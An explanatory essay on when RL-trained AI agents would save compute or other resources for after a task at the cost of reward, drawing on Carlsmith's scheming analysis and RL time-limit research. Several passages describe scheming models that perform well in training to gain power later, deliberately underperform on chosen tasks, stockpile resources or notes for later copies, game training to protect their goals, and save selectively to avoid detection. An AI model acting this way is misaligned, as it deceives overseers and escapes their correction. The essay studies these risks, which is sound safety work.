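# Conserving resources and effort for later use at the expense of current task reward

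## What does it mean for a trained model to save for later?

An AI agent has a budget of 100 units of compute for a programming task. It stops at 80, although using the other 20 would have improved its chance of passing the tests, because it expects them to be useful after the task. Developers train agents like this one by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If the score depends only on the tests, the agent has given up some of its expected score for something the score doesn't measure. An agent might save time, money, credentials or other people's goodwill in the same way. Such cases matter to AI safety researchers because an agent with aims beyond its training tasks would have a motive to save, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such aims.

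### How reinforcement learning treats the unspent units

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains reinforcement learning with the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, because those choices lead to more reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature.

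For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A rollout is one complete response or, for an agent, one complete attempt at a task. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the whole response receives a single reward, usually with no discount for delay. In the notation of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training with random rewards, the aim is to raise the expected reward

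$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a task from the training set, $y$ is the response of the policy $\pi_\theta$, $r$ is the reward, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. The training algorithm samples responses, scores them and then moves the parameters a small step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \hat{g}$. Here $\hat{g}$ is an estimate of the direction in which expected reward rises, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This step is a gradient update. Each sampled response contributes a pull towards making that same response more likely, and its reward sets the strength of the pull.

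Suppose the agent that stops at 80 passes the tests 70% of the time when it stops there and 74% of the time when it spends all 100 units, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A rollout that stops at 80 and passes earns the same reward as one that spends 100 and passes, so the update after it makes stopping early more likely. Spending the full budget earns more only on average, because it leads to a pass slightly more often. The reward gap is this difference of 0.04 in expected reward. Since $r(x,y)$ doesn't include the 20 unspent units, nothing else in training counts against the agent's habit under this scoring.

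### Where an episode ends

A model can save for after a task only if the task has an end, and that end can be hard to locate. OpenAI's introductory text *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* gives "episode" and "rollout" as common names for a sequence of states and actions. Carlsmith (2023) needed a more exact definition in *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether advanced models might perform well in training in order to gain power later. The answer depends on how far ahead training pushes a model to look.

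Carlsmith therefore separates two concepts. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, giving reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's interaction with one user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for ignoring consequences. The test is whether those consequences causally affect the model's updates. If a model acts, gains some coins a little later, and then receives an update that depends on how many coins it gained, the coins fall inside the incentivized episode. In his example, a training run starts on 1 January 2023 and finishes on 1 July. No update in that run can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months and may be far shorter.

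His running example is a model trained to get as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. Even if its updates depend only on those ten minutes, training could still produce a model that aims to maximise gold coins over all time. Such a model might collect just as many coins in the ten minutes as a model with the narrower goal. Or it might collect somewhat fewer and keep its goal anyway, because training has slack, meaning that a policy can fall short of the highest reward without being changed.

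The two kinds of episode often coincide, because developers tend to reset the environment between attempts and score each attempt separately. But they can differ. Carlsmith points out that the usual language model architecture lets training reward computation at one token that helps predict later tokens. Someone who treated each token prediction as a separate episode would therefore wrongly conclude that language models have no incentive to prepare for later tokens.

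Carlsmith's second case involves saving in its simplest form. Each day an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the developers have decided to call a day an episode. If training pushes the agent to give, then the day was never the incentivized episode. Carlsmith reports that plain policy-gradient methods, which include the update above, learn to take the 1, and he cites 2020 experiments with simple agents by Krueger and colleagues. In the same experiments, a different algorithm learned to give under some settings. The developers' label is therefore weak evidence of which episode training incentivizes, and one has to look at what the updates actually depend on.

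The same applies to the 20 units of compute. Suppose they go to a second agent working on the same codebase. If the first agent's update depends partly on how well the second one does, saving them is ordinary good planning within one episode. If the update depends only on the first agent's own result, the second agent's work falls outside the episode, even if it begins a minute later. Carlsmith always uses "episode" on its own to mean the incentivized episode, which is the one that determines whether saving reduces reward.

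### Goals that reach past the end

A beyond-episode goal gives weight to outcomes after the episode has ended. The carry-over value of a leftover unit of compute is the weight that such a goal gives it. Without carry-over value, the agent has no beyond-episode reason to stop at 80.

Carlsmith argues that a model could have goals that extend past the end of an episode, even if training doesn't reward them, because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve a maths problem in five minutes may simply want the problem solved, and the limit doesn't imply that it is indifferent to whether anybody solves it in the sixth minute. A model may also track time in units other than minutes. It might learn that it has 100 clicks or keystrokes for an assistant's task, and it is unclear how that budget would translate into calendar time in less artificial settings. Carlsmith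 thinks this uncertainty makes goals that extend past the episode more likely. A model can also lack such goals without having any concept of an episode. If it cares only that its answer is honest, and not about the answer's consequences, then nothing after the episode matters to it.

The model that saves need not be the one that benefits later. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides models whose final goal is reward into those that pursue it for the current episode and those that pursue it for a larger "self", such as every model with the same weights. For a model of the second kind, leaving compute for another copy could count as a gain.

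Carlsmith gives two reasons not to expect beyond-episode goals to arise. Training doesn't directly push a model towards such goals, since no update depends on what happens after the episode. Training also punishes these goals to the extent that they lead the model to sacrifice reward on the episode. In his example, the maths model has five minutes to work on the problem. It calculates that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it writes an impassioned letter to the world, calling for a solution within the next century, than if it works on the problem now. The letter scores badly, and the update makes the model less likely to write such letters.

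A goal that covers the next century is punished only if it changes what the model does in its five minutes. Otherwise it loses no reward, and training has no difference in reward to act on. The letter is also an extreme case, since it uses the whole budget and leaves the problem untouched. An agent that keeps back a fifth of its compute may lose very little reward.

A commenter on the forum version of Carlsmith's discussion of episodes objected to the other half of the claim, calling the concept of an incentivized episode confused. On this view, a definition can settle which events cause the updates but not what the model learns from them. Developers could reward behaviour that suggests a concern for next year, and the resulting pressure towards that concern would be real even if every reward arrived within minutes. Carlsmith grants much of this. He accepts that if a company rewards a model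 in the short term for actions that look likely to raise long-term profit, it is natural to speak of direct pressure towards the longer-term goal. He still calls the goal beyond-episode, because the updates depend on predicted profit rather than actual profit.

The agent with 100 units, then, can earn reward for leaving 20 unspent if a human grader likes to see thrift, but not if the tests alone decide the reward.

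Carlsmith holds that the argument applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a month, because a month is still finite, and time continues after it. Episodes in actual training are modest in length. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that he expected reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". Carlsmith suspects that month-long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since a model that has practised reasoning about distant consequences has more of the abilities such goals need, though he calls part of that intuition very hazy.

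### Withholding, stockpiling and thinking ahead

Withholding means leaving part of the budget unused, as the agent does when it stops at 80. This lowers the score by whatever the unused part would have added, which can be nothing if the task was already finished. Stockpiling means spending effort during the task to build up something for afterwards. An agent might use 20 of its 100 units to open an account it could draw on later, or to store notes where a later copy of itself would find them. This lowers the score at least as much as withholding those units would, and somebody may notice the stockpiling. The LessWrong post says that a model leaving clues for future episodes likewise wastes actions and reasoning, and that a monitor may occasionally punish the attempt. The letter to the world is closer to stockpiling than to withholding, because none of the five minutes is left over.

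A model with long-term goals can also lose reward by thinking about them. Carlsmith says a scheming model (one that performs well in training as a way to gain power later) would have to do extra reasoning, such as working out that good performance serves its goal, or checking whether it is time to escape. He gives a rough estimate for the simplest part of this reasoning. If a network has fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, and the reasoning takes at least ten, it uses around 0.1% of the compute that could have gone towards reward. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that such losses of compute don't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

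An agent with the goal keeps using resources on such reasoning, which leaves nothing for later use. For the agent with 100 units, saving means withholding or stockpiling. An agent can think briefly about the future and then decide to spend the rest of its budget on the task, in which case the task loses only the resources used for thinking.

Much of what looks like saving serves the current task. An agent might hold back 20 units while it writes a program so that it can test and repair the program at the end, which will usually raise its score. It might also keep 20 units in reserve for an error that never occurs. It then finishes with as many unused units as an agent that was saving them for after the task, even though keeping the reserve may have been the best plan for earning reward. The amount left over is therefore weak evidence of an agent's motive. If both agents learned, before stopping,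 that using the remaining units would raise the score and that the task would have no later use for them, the agent with the reserve would use them, while the agent with a goal beyond the episode might not.

### Why the cost of saving matters

Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed model, aware of its situation and somewhat better than humans, would come out of training by baseline methods performing well in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later. Such a strategy requires a goal that extends past the episode. If that goal regularly makes the model save, and saving regularly reduces reward, ordinary training works against the goal even if nobody detects it. The goal can persist if occasions to save are rare or the lost reward is tiny. In Carlsmith's gold-coin case, for example, a model might acquire the goal of getting coins over all time because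 training gave it few chances to trade coins now for coins later.

He proposes that developers create those chances on purpose, by offering the model a trade between coins during the episode and more coins afterwards, and then train against the choice to wait. He expects this to work best before the model has situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is in training and of how training works. A model with that knowledge can refuse the trade to protect its goal of getting coins over all time, because taking the coins now avoids the update that would change that goal. Using such knowledge to aim at reward is called training-gaming. An agent that did it would spend all 100 units and keep its beyond-episode goal. How far training removes long-term goals in practice is disputed, and part of the dispute is whether training is more likely to involve an agent that saves or one that has learned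 not to.

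## When does a policy hold resources back, and what does that cost?

The agent that stops at 80 units of compute gives up 0.04 of expected reward to keep the other 20, or 0.002 per unit. An agent would rather stop at 80 than use everything if it values each leftover unit at more than 0.002 of reward. Making the same comparison one unit at a time gives a general rule for when a policy saves and how much reward it loses.

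### The stopping rule

Let $B$ be the budget and $R(x)$ the expected reward from spending $x$ units on the task. Assume for now that every unit earns something, but less than the unit before it. Let $m$ be what one leftover unit is worth to the policy, measured in reward. It equals the unit's carry-over value times the weight the policy gives later outcomes relative to task reward. Suppose a leftover unit would raise the chance of some later success by 0.03, and the policy gives that success a twentieth of the weight it gives the current task. Then $m$ is 0.0015. A policy can have a low $m$ because it gives later outcomes little weight, or because leftover units would do little to improve them.

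The policy chooses $x$, between 0 and $B$, to maximise

$$U(x) = R(x) + m(B - x).$$

The derivative of this is $U'(x) = R'(x) - m$, where $R'(x)$ is the marginal return, the extra reward per unit at that level of spending. As long as the marginal return is above $m$, the policy does better by spending the next unit on the task. Since returns fall as spending rises, there is a single point $x^*$ at which to stop, where

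$$R'(x^*) = m.$$

The policy spends everything if even the last unit of the budget earns at least $m$, so that $R'(B) \ge m$, and spends nothing if the first unit earns less than $m$. The reward gap is $R(B) - R(x^*)$.

The policy's own choice puts a ceiling on this loss. It could have spent everything and it preferred to stop at $x^*$, so the leftover units must be worth at least as much to it as the reward they would have earned:

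$$R(B) - R(x^*) \le m(B - x^*).$$

This holds whatever the shape of $R$, provided the policy judges the returns correctly. A policy with an $m$ of 0.0015 loses at most 0.03 by saving 20 units. The agent that gives up 0.04 to save 20 units must have an $m$ of at least 0.002.

The formula gives task reward a weight of 1, which suits a policy with mixed motives. Carlsmith describes models that want reward partly for its own sake and partly as a route to power. A pure schemer wants it only as a route to power, so $R(x)$ would stand for how far a good score protects its long-term plans. Carlsmith thinks schemers might pursue reward most of the time and sacrifice it on chosen occasions, for example by deliberately doing badly at a security task, though he says how often they would do this is an open question. A schemer that saved resources in this way would have $m$ near zero on most tasks and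 high on a few. The risk of discovery would lower $m$ further, because humans who caught a schemer could study it and warn others.

### An easy task, a hard task and a hopeless one

Suppose the budget is 100 units and the chance of passing is

$$R(x) = 1 - e^{-x/t}.$$

A larger $t$ means a harder task, because $t$ is the number of units of compute after which the chance of failure has fallen to about 37%. This curve describes an agent that keeps making fresh attempts at one problem. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ independent attempts as $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. That is the same curve, with $t = -1/\ln(1-p)$. If each attempt uses one unit of compute, a single attempt succeeds 3.9% of the time on an easy task with $t = 25$ and 1% of the time on a hard task with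 $t = 100$.

The marginal return is $R'(x) = \frac{1}{t}e^{-x/t}$. Setting it equal to $m$ gives

$$x^* = t \ln\frac{1}{mt}, \qquad R(B) - R(x^*) = mt - e^{-B/t},$$

as long as the stopping point falls between 0 and $B$.

Suppose a policy values each leftover unit at $m = 0.0015$. On the easy task, the hundredth unit would raise its chance of passing by only about 0.0007, so the policy spends about 82 units and keeps 18. This lowers its chance of passing from 0.982 to 0.963, a reward gap of 0.019. On the hard task, the hundredth unit raises the chance of passing by 0.0037, more than twice $m$. With the same $m$, the policy therefore spends all 100 units and loses no reward.

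The policy saves on the hard task only when $m$ is above 0.0037, about two and a half times its original value. The table gives the result for a range of values.

| Worth of a leftover unit ($m$) | Easy task: units saved | Easy task: reward gap | Hard task: units saved | Hard task: reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 7.8 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0015 | 17.9 | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
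| 0.003 | 35.2 | 0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.004 | 42.4 | 0.082 | 8.4 | 0.032 |
| 0.005 | 48.0 | 0.107 | 30.7 | 0.132 |
| 0.006 | 52.6 | 0.132 | 48.9 | 0.232 |

Once the policy starts to save on the hard task, its losses grow quickly. At an $m$ of 0.004, each unit it saves lowers reward by about 0.004 on the hard task and by half that on the easy one. By 0.005, the policy loses more reward on the hard task than on the easy one, even though it saves fewer units on the hard task. As the policy puts more weight on later outcomes, most of the loss therefore shifts from easy tasks to hard ones.

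On a very hard task with $t = 1000$, an attempt succeeds once in a thousand times. Even the first unit earns only 0.001, so the policy with an $m$ of 0.0015 doesn't start. Spending the whole budget would have given it a 9.5% chance of passing, so the reward gap is 0.095, five times the gap on the easy task. An observer would probably describe this as giving up rather than saving. At this $m$, the policy spends everything on tasks where a single attempt succeeds between roughly 0.2% and 2.9% of the time, and keeps something back on easier or harder tasks.

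The policy also does better if it can tell easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose it has 100 units for each of two tasks, one easy and one hard, and saves 18 units in total. Saving all 18 on the easy task lowers its reward by 0.019, while saving nine on each lowers it by 0.043. *Settle* (2026), a paper on training models to stop reasoning sooner, found a similar difference in practice. A Qwen3 model that learned when to stop reached 94.73% accuracy with an average of 2,904 tokens, while the untrained model with a fixed token limit reached 87.70% with 3,115. A policy that saves selectively can hold back a good deal with little loss of reward, which makes the saving harder to detect from its scores.

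### Why a weak concern for later costs little

On the hard task, a policy with an $m$ of 0.003 saves nothing and behaves as it would if it didn't care about the future. Under the stopping rule, concern for later outcomes has no effect on spending whenever the last unit of the budget earns at least $m$. Someone who watches an agent use its whole budget on hard tasks therefore can't conclude that it has no goal beyond the episode, only that its $m$ is lower than the return on the last unit. Training also has nothing to correct on such tasks.

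Where the last unit earns nothing, even a very weak concern makes the policy save, but the saving is cheap. For a small number of leftover units $s$, the reward gap is approximately

$$R(B) - R(B - s) \approx R'(B)\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|R''(B)|\,s^2,$$

where $R''(B)$ measures how fast the marginal return is falling at the end of the budget. If returns have flattened out by then, $R'(B)$ is zero and only the second term remains. The gap then grows with the square of the amount saved. Consider a task on which the chance of passing is $0.9 - 0.00005(100 - x)^2$, so that it levels off at 0.9 just as the budget runs out. Saving 10 units costs 0.005, and saving 20 costs 0.02. A policy with an $m$ of 0.0015 saves 15 units and loses 0.011. If its $m$ were half as large, it would save half as many units and lose a quarter as much.

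The exponential curve never becomes completely flat, so the easy task in the worked example is an intermediate case. About 0.013 of its 0.019 reward gap comes from the first term. Some current systems reach a nearly flat stretch. On the tests in *GIM* (2026), GPT 5.4 Pro gained almost nothing when its thinking budget rose from high to extra-high, although several other models gained a lot between low and high.

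In the extreme case, the task is already finished. If the agent has a correct program after 60 units and can't improve its score, it can keep the other 40 without losing any reward. A policy that optimizes only for reward is indifferent between keeping those units and using them, so even a slight weight on later use is enough to make it keep them.

### When the agent can check its own work

The worked example assumes that the agent can't tell whether it has already succeeded. Many programming agents can, because they can run the tests themselves. Suppose that on the easy task the agent makes one attempt per unit, checks each attempt, and stops as soon as one passes. If it knows how hard the task is, earlier failures don't change the next attempt's 3.9% chance of passing. That is far above the 0.0015 it would gain by keeping the unit, so it continues until it succeeds or runs out. It passes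 98% of the time, as often as an agent that always spends the full budget, so the reward gap is zero even though it has about 75 units left on average.

Checking makes an even bigger difference on the hard task. A policy with an $m$ of 0.005 saves about 31 units and loses 0.132 when it can't check its attempts. When it can, it never stops early, because each new attempt adds a 1% chance of success, which is worth twice as much as the unit it uses. So the losses in the table apply to tasks where the agent can't see the result in advance, such as those with hidden tests or a human grader.

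An agent that doesn't know how hard a problem is learns something from each failure. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out what happens when a set of problems varies in difficulty. If the chance of success per attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the share solved within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

This approaches 1 much more slowly than the exponential curve, because the problems that remain are increasingly the hard ones. After $k$ failures, the next attempt therefore succeeds with probability $1/(k+2)$, which falls from 50% on the first attempt to about 1% on the hundredth. An agent that can check its work and has an $m$ of 0.0015 would still use the whole budget if it kept failing. An agent that had to fix the number of attempts in advance would make only about 25, keeping three quarters of its budget and lowering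 its probability of success by 0.029.

How much a policy saves therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With the same budget and the same $m$, the agent that works blind keeps 18 units on the easy task, none on the hard one and 75 on this mixture.

### Thresholds, contests and overthinking

Some tasks give no reward until the agent has spent a minimum amount. Suppose a program needs 80 units of work before it runs at all, and earns a reward of 1 if it runs. The marginal return is then zero except at the eightieth unit, so the stopping rule gives no useful guidance. The policy has to compare whole plans instead, either spending 80 units and keeping 20 or spending nothing and keeping 100. It does the task as long as 80 leftover units are worth less than the reward, which means an $m$ below 0.0125. Below that threshold it saves 20 units without losing any reward, but above it the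 policy abandons the task and loses the entire reward.

If the program needs all 100 units, the policy can't save even one without failing. Saving one unit loses as much reward as saving the whole budget, so the loss no longer starts small and grows with the amount saved. The policy spends everything if $m$ is below 0.01 and nothing if it is above. Uncertainty about how many units the program needs smooths the loss curve, but doesn't always bring back gradual saving. If the agent assigns equal probability to every threshold from 0 to 100, each unit spent adds 0.01 to its chance of success, and the policy again spends everything when $m$ is below 0.01 and nothing when it is above.

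The value of leftover resources can have thresholds too. Suppose that saved compute is useful only in blocks of 30 units, because a later run needs at least that much. If the policy values a block at 0.045, that is still 0.0015 per unit. On the easy task with the exponential curve, keeping 30 units lowers the reward by 0.042, so the policy keeps the block. That is more than twice the 0.019 it lost when it could save any amount. On the hard task, keeping the block would lower the reward by 0.129, so the policy uses all its compute, as before.

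In a contest, the value of a unit depends on what the rival does. Suppose two agents have 100 units each, the one that spends more wins a reward of 1, and a coin toss decides ties. If both spend everything, each wins half the time. An agent that instead keeps back a single unit is certain to lose, so its expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0. Neither agent has a reason to save until $m$, the later value of each saved unit, exceeds 0.005, when keeping all 100 units is worth more than an even chance of winning.

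Many contests are less strict than this, and an agent that spends slightly less than its rival still has a good chance of winning. Suppose each agent's chance of winning equals its share of what the two spend, and both have an $m$ of 0.004. Each does best to stop at 62.5 units when the other does the same. Each then wins half the time, as it would if both spent 100. But an agent that spent 100 against a rival that stopped at 62.5 would win 62% of the time, so the reward gap is 0.115. So when a model trains against copies of itself, its average score won't fall if all the copies save, but a rollout in which it happens to spend more will still tend to score better.

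On some tasks, spending more also does harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that leaves the answer unchanged, and so is only wasteful, from reasoning that makes the answer worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks models' answers to individual problems as they reason and records when a correct answer becomes incorrect. It finds that longer reasoning is associated with abandoning correct answers, and that the model R1-32B keeps benefiting from extra reasoning for longer than the model s1-32B. How much a model can save without loss therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

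In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to elicit this effect. They asked simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant mathematical statements. The correct answer was always 2. When they prompted Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 85–90%. They also let models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five irrelevant statements in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as the answers got longer.

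The R1 result is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, since a model that is already confused may write more. R1 didn't show the same decline when Gema and colleagues controlled the length through the prompt. The tasks are also unusual. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as models reasoned for longer.

When spending past a certain point lowers the reward, it is best to stop at the peak, and the reward gap is the peak reward minus what the saving policy earns. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is $0.9 - 0.0001(x - 60)^2$, which peaks at 60 units and falls to 0.74 at 100. A policy that maximizes only reward stops at 60. One with an $m$ of 0.0015 stops at 52.5 and loses 0.006. Both leave much of the budget unspent, and the difference between them is small.

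A model may not be able to locate its peak, though. If it tends to reason until the budget runs out, it scores 0.74 on this task, while the model that saves scores 0.894. Here, giving weight to later outcomes raises the reward, so training would favour it over spending the whole budget.

### Budgets that carry over

The stopping rule also applies when leftover resources can be used within the same episode. Meir and colleagues study a model that has one budget for a pool of problems, such as a coding agent whose developers judge it by how many issues it resolves. In one illustration, a model has 120 attempts for eight problems. If it works on each problem until it solves it, it gets stuck on the third, uses up the remaining attempts and never reaches the other five. Meir and colleagues propose that the model make one attempt at a time, moving each unsolved problem to the back of the queue.

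The reason is that the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a different problem. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half the problems and a 2% chance on the other half, and the model can't tell which is which. The first attempt at a fresh problem then has a 26% chance of success. After one failure, the problem is more likely to be a hard one, and the next attempt has an 18% chance. After two failures, the chance is 12%. In the stopping rule, $m$ is the 26% chance of solving a fresh problem, so the model should move on after a single failure. Meir and colleagues prove that moving on after every attempt is the best way to divide independent attempts among problems, whatever the mix of difficulties.

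If training scores the model on the whole pool, this earns the most reward. A model that applied the same habit to a single problem with its own budget would give up after one failure and lose most of the reward it could have earned. It would give up because it had learned a value of $m$ that was correct for the pool but is wrong for the single problem, not because it had a goal beyond the episode.

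Government agencies face a similar choice when their budgets expire. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied procurement by the US federal government, where many budgets lapse at the end of the fiscal year. An agency can't use leftover money after that, so its $m$ is zero and it has a reason to pay for any project that does some good. If it expects Congress to respond to unspent money by cutting its next budget, $m$ is negative, and it may even pay for projects that do no good.

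Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, or about 9% of the year's total. An agency may hold money back in case of an emergency and spend it when the emergency doesn't come, much as an agent might keep 20 units in reserve for an error that never occurs, so the rush alone doesn't prove waste. The quality of the projects is better evidence. Liebman and Mahoney found that information technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings, as one would expect if the last of the money went to projects with low returns.

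They also analysed the gains from letting agencies roll unused funds over into the next fiscal year. The Justice Department can already do this with some of its money. A dollar it saves can pay for a project next year, so the dollar's $m$ stays above zero as the deadline approaches. The department therefore has a reason to turn down a weak project that another agency would fund to avoid losing the money.

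## Does the training algorithm give leftover resources any value?

The Justice Department's reason to save comes from its budget rules. For a model in training, the equivalent rules are part of the training algorithm. For any action during a task, the total that training tries to raise is

$$G = R_{\text{task}} + \gamma V_{\text{after}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward on the task, $V_{\text{after}}$ is any value the algorithm counts from after the task, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a weight between 0 and 1. $V_{\text{after}}$ differs from $m$, which is the value the policy places on a leftover unit. Suppose 20 leftover units add 0.05 to $\gamma V_{\text{after}}$. The agent that stops at 80 then gets 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75, more than the 0.74 it would get by using everything, so training favours stopping early. If the leftover units add nothing, stopping early gets 0.04 less than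 using everything, however highly the policy values them.

### One task, then a full reset

In the simplest setup, the model makes one attempt at a task, receives one score, and starts the next task with a fresh budget, so $V_{\text{after}}$ is zero. Many developers train language models this way with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and compares them. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, write the advantage of attempt $j$ among $S$ attempts as

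$$A_j = R_j - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R_s.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If every attempt in the group passes, all the advantages are zero, so comparing the attempts doesn't affect how many resources the model uses.

Developers can also reward leftover resources directly. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a training method by Song and Zheng that gives more reward for unused response length when all attempts at a problem are correct. A model can earn that reward even if it has no later use for the tokens.

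### A time limit as a true end

The same question arose earlier for simulated robots and small games, where developers usually cut an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues compared two ways of treating the cut-off in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). One treats the limit as a true end, so nothing after it counts. They argue that the agent then needs to know how much time remains, so they added the remaining time to its input.

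Their simplest example has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it gets a reward of -1 for every further step there. The best plan is to wait in A until the last step and then jump. An agent whose input includes the time can learn this plan. Without that input, the last step looks like all the others, so the agent can do no better than stay in A.

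On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, the agent with the clock learned to throw itself forward just before the 300-step limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Its balance was a resource with no value after step 300, so the agent used it up for a little extra distance. This is the same kind of full expenditure as using the last 20 units of compute.

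An agent can also become more willing to take risks as time runs out. In another of their tasks, a car is nine slots from an exit, behind a slow queue. Waiting moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. I assume the car stays where it is in the remaining 10% of cases. With unlimited time, a car that always waited would eventually reach the exit, while one that always overtook would succeed about 35% of the time. With little time left, a car that only waits may have little chance of reaching the exit. The agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risk to the time and distance left, whereas agents that couldn't observe it settled on fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

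In a grid with two goals, a learning error can make an agent seem to care about what happens after the episode ends. Reaching one goal earns 50 and the other 20, each move loses 1, and the episode lasts three steps. An agent that can see how much time is left goes to the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stays put. An agent that can't see the time left sets off for the nearest goal even when it can't arrive in time. Its estimates average over episodes that continue and episodes that stop, so a goal that is out of reach keeps some of its value. When the agent is two moves from the larger goal with one step left, moving can only lose 1, yet the formula Pardo and colleagues give puts the value of that position at about 31. The agent gives up reward for progress it can't use before the limit, even though it isn't aiming for anything after the limit.

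### A time limit that the algorithm looks past

Sometimes developers want behaviour that continues indefinitely and use a time limit only to give the agent varied experience. Pardo and colleagues argue that the algorithm should then estimate the reward that would have followed the cut-off. Replacing unobserved reward with the algorithm's own estimate is called bootstrapping. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the target for learning is

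$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended,} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated future reward from $s'$.

With this change, the agent on the grid learned to head for the goal worth 50, even from positions where it couldn't reach it in three steps. The Hopper agent no longer dived. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In other episodes, an upright robot had gone on to earn more reward, so the algorithm gave the agent credit for finishing an episode upright, even though the simulation then reset and the robot earned nothing more.

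Leftover compute could gain value in the same way, but only if the estimate $\hat v$ took the remaining compute as an input and having more of it led to more reward in other episodes. However, the agent that stops at 80 and submits its program ends the task itself, so the first line of the formula applies and its 20 leftover units earn nothing. For them to earn credit, time would have to run out while the agent was still working.

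GRPO doesn't use a learned estimate of future reward. In the standard setup, it scores each finished response as a whole, so it doesn't bootstrap. The treatment of the cut-off matters for other language-model algorithms that do learn such an estimate, including PPO, which Pardo and colleagues used for their robots.

### Saving for the next day's agent

In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses between taking 1 today and giving 10 to the next day's agent. Giving is the better choice when $10\gamma$ is greater than 1, where $\gamma$ is the weight that training gives the next day's reward. If $\gamma$ is zero, giving 10,000 would be as bad a choice as giving 10.

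Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a version with smaller stakes. Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 at the current step and adds 1 at the next, which gives these rewards:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. But at any single step, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. The researchers set $\gamma$ to zero because they wanted agents that ignored the future, so they counted cooperation as a failure. Their policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, almost always learned to defect.

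This changed when they added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, ranked only by reward on the last step before each replacement. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, agents often learned to cooperate. The payoffs may explain this. A lone defector among cooperators earns 1/2 on its first step, because it cooperated before, but then earns −1/2 per step while the cooperators earn 0, so it is likely to be replaced. Replacement selects among whole learners, each with its own past, so it favours those whose earlier actions left them in a good position.

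Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation when replacement happened after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. They suggest the algorithm also exploited a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the benefit.

They tested this idea with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If past cooperation and past defection were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, so the two estimates can end up almost equal. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, with both estimates at about −0.07. In these runs, the agent was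 given a made-up memory of a bad result from defecting and began as though it had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

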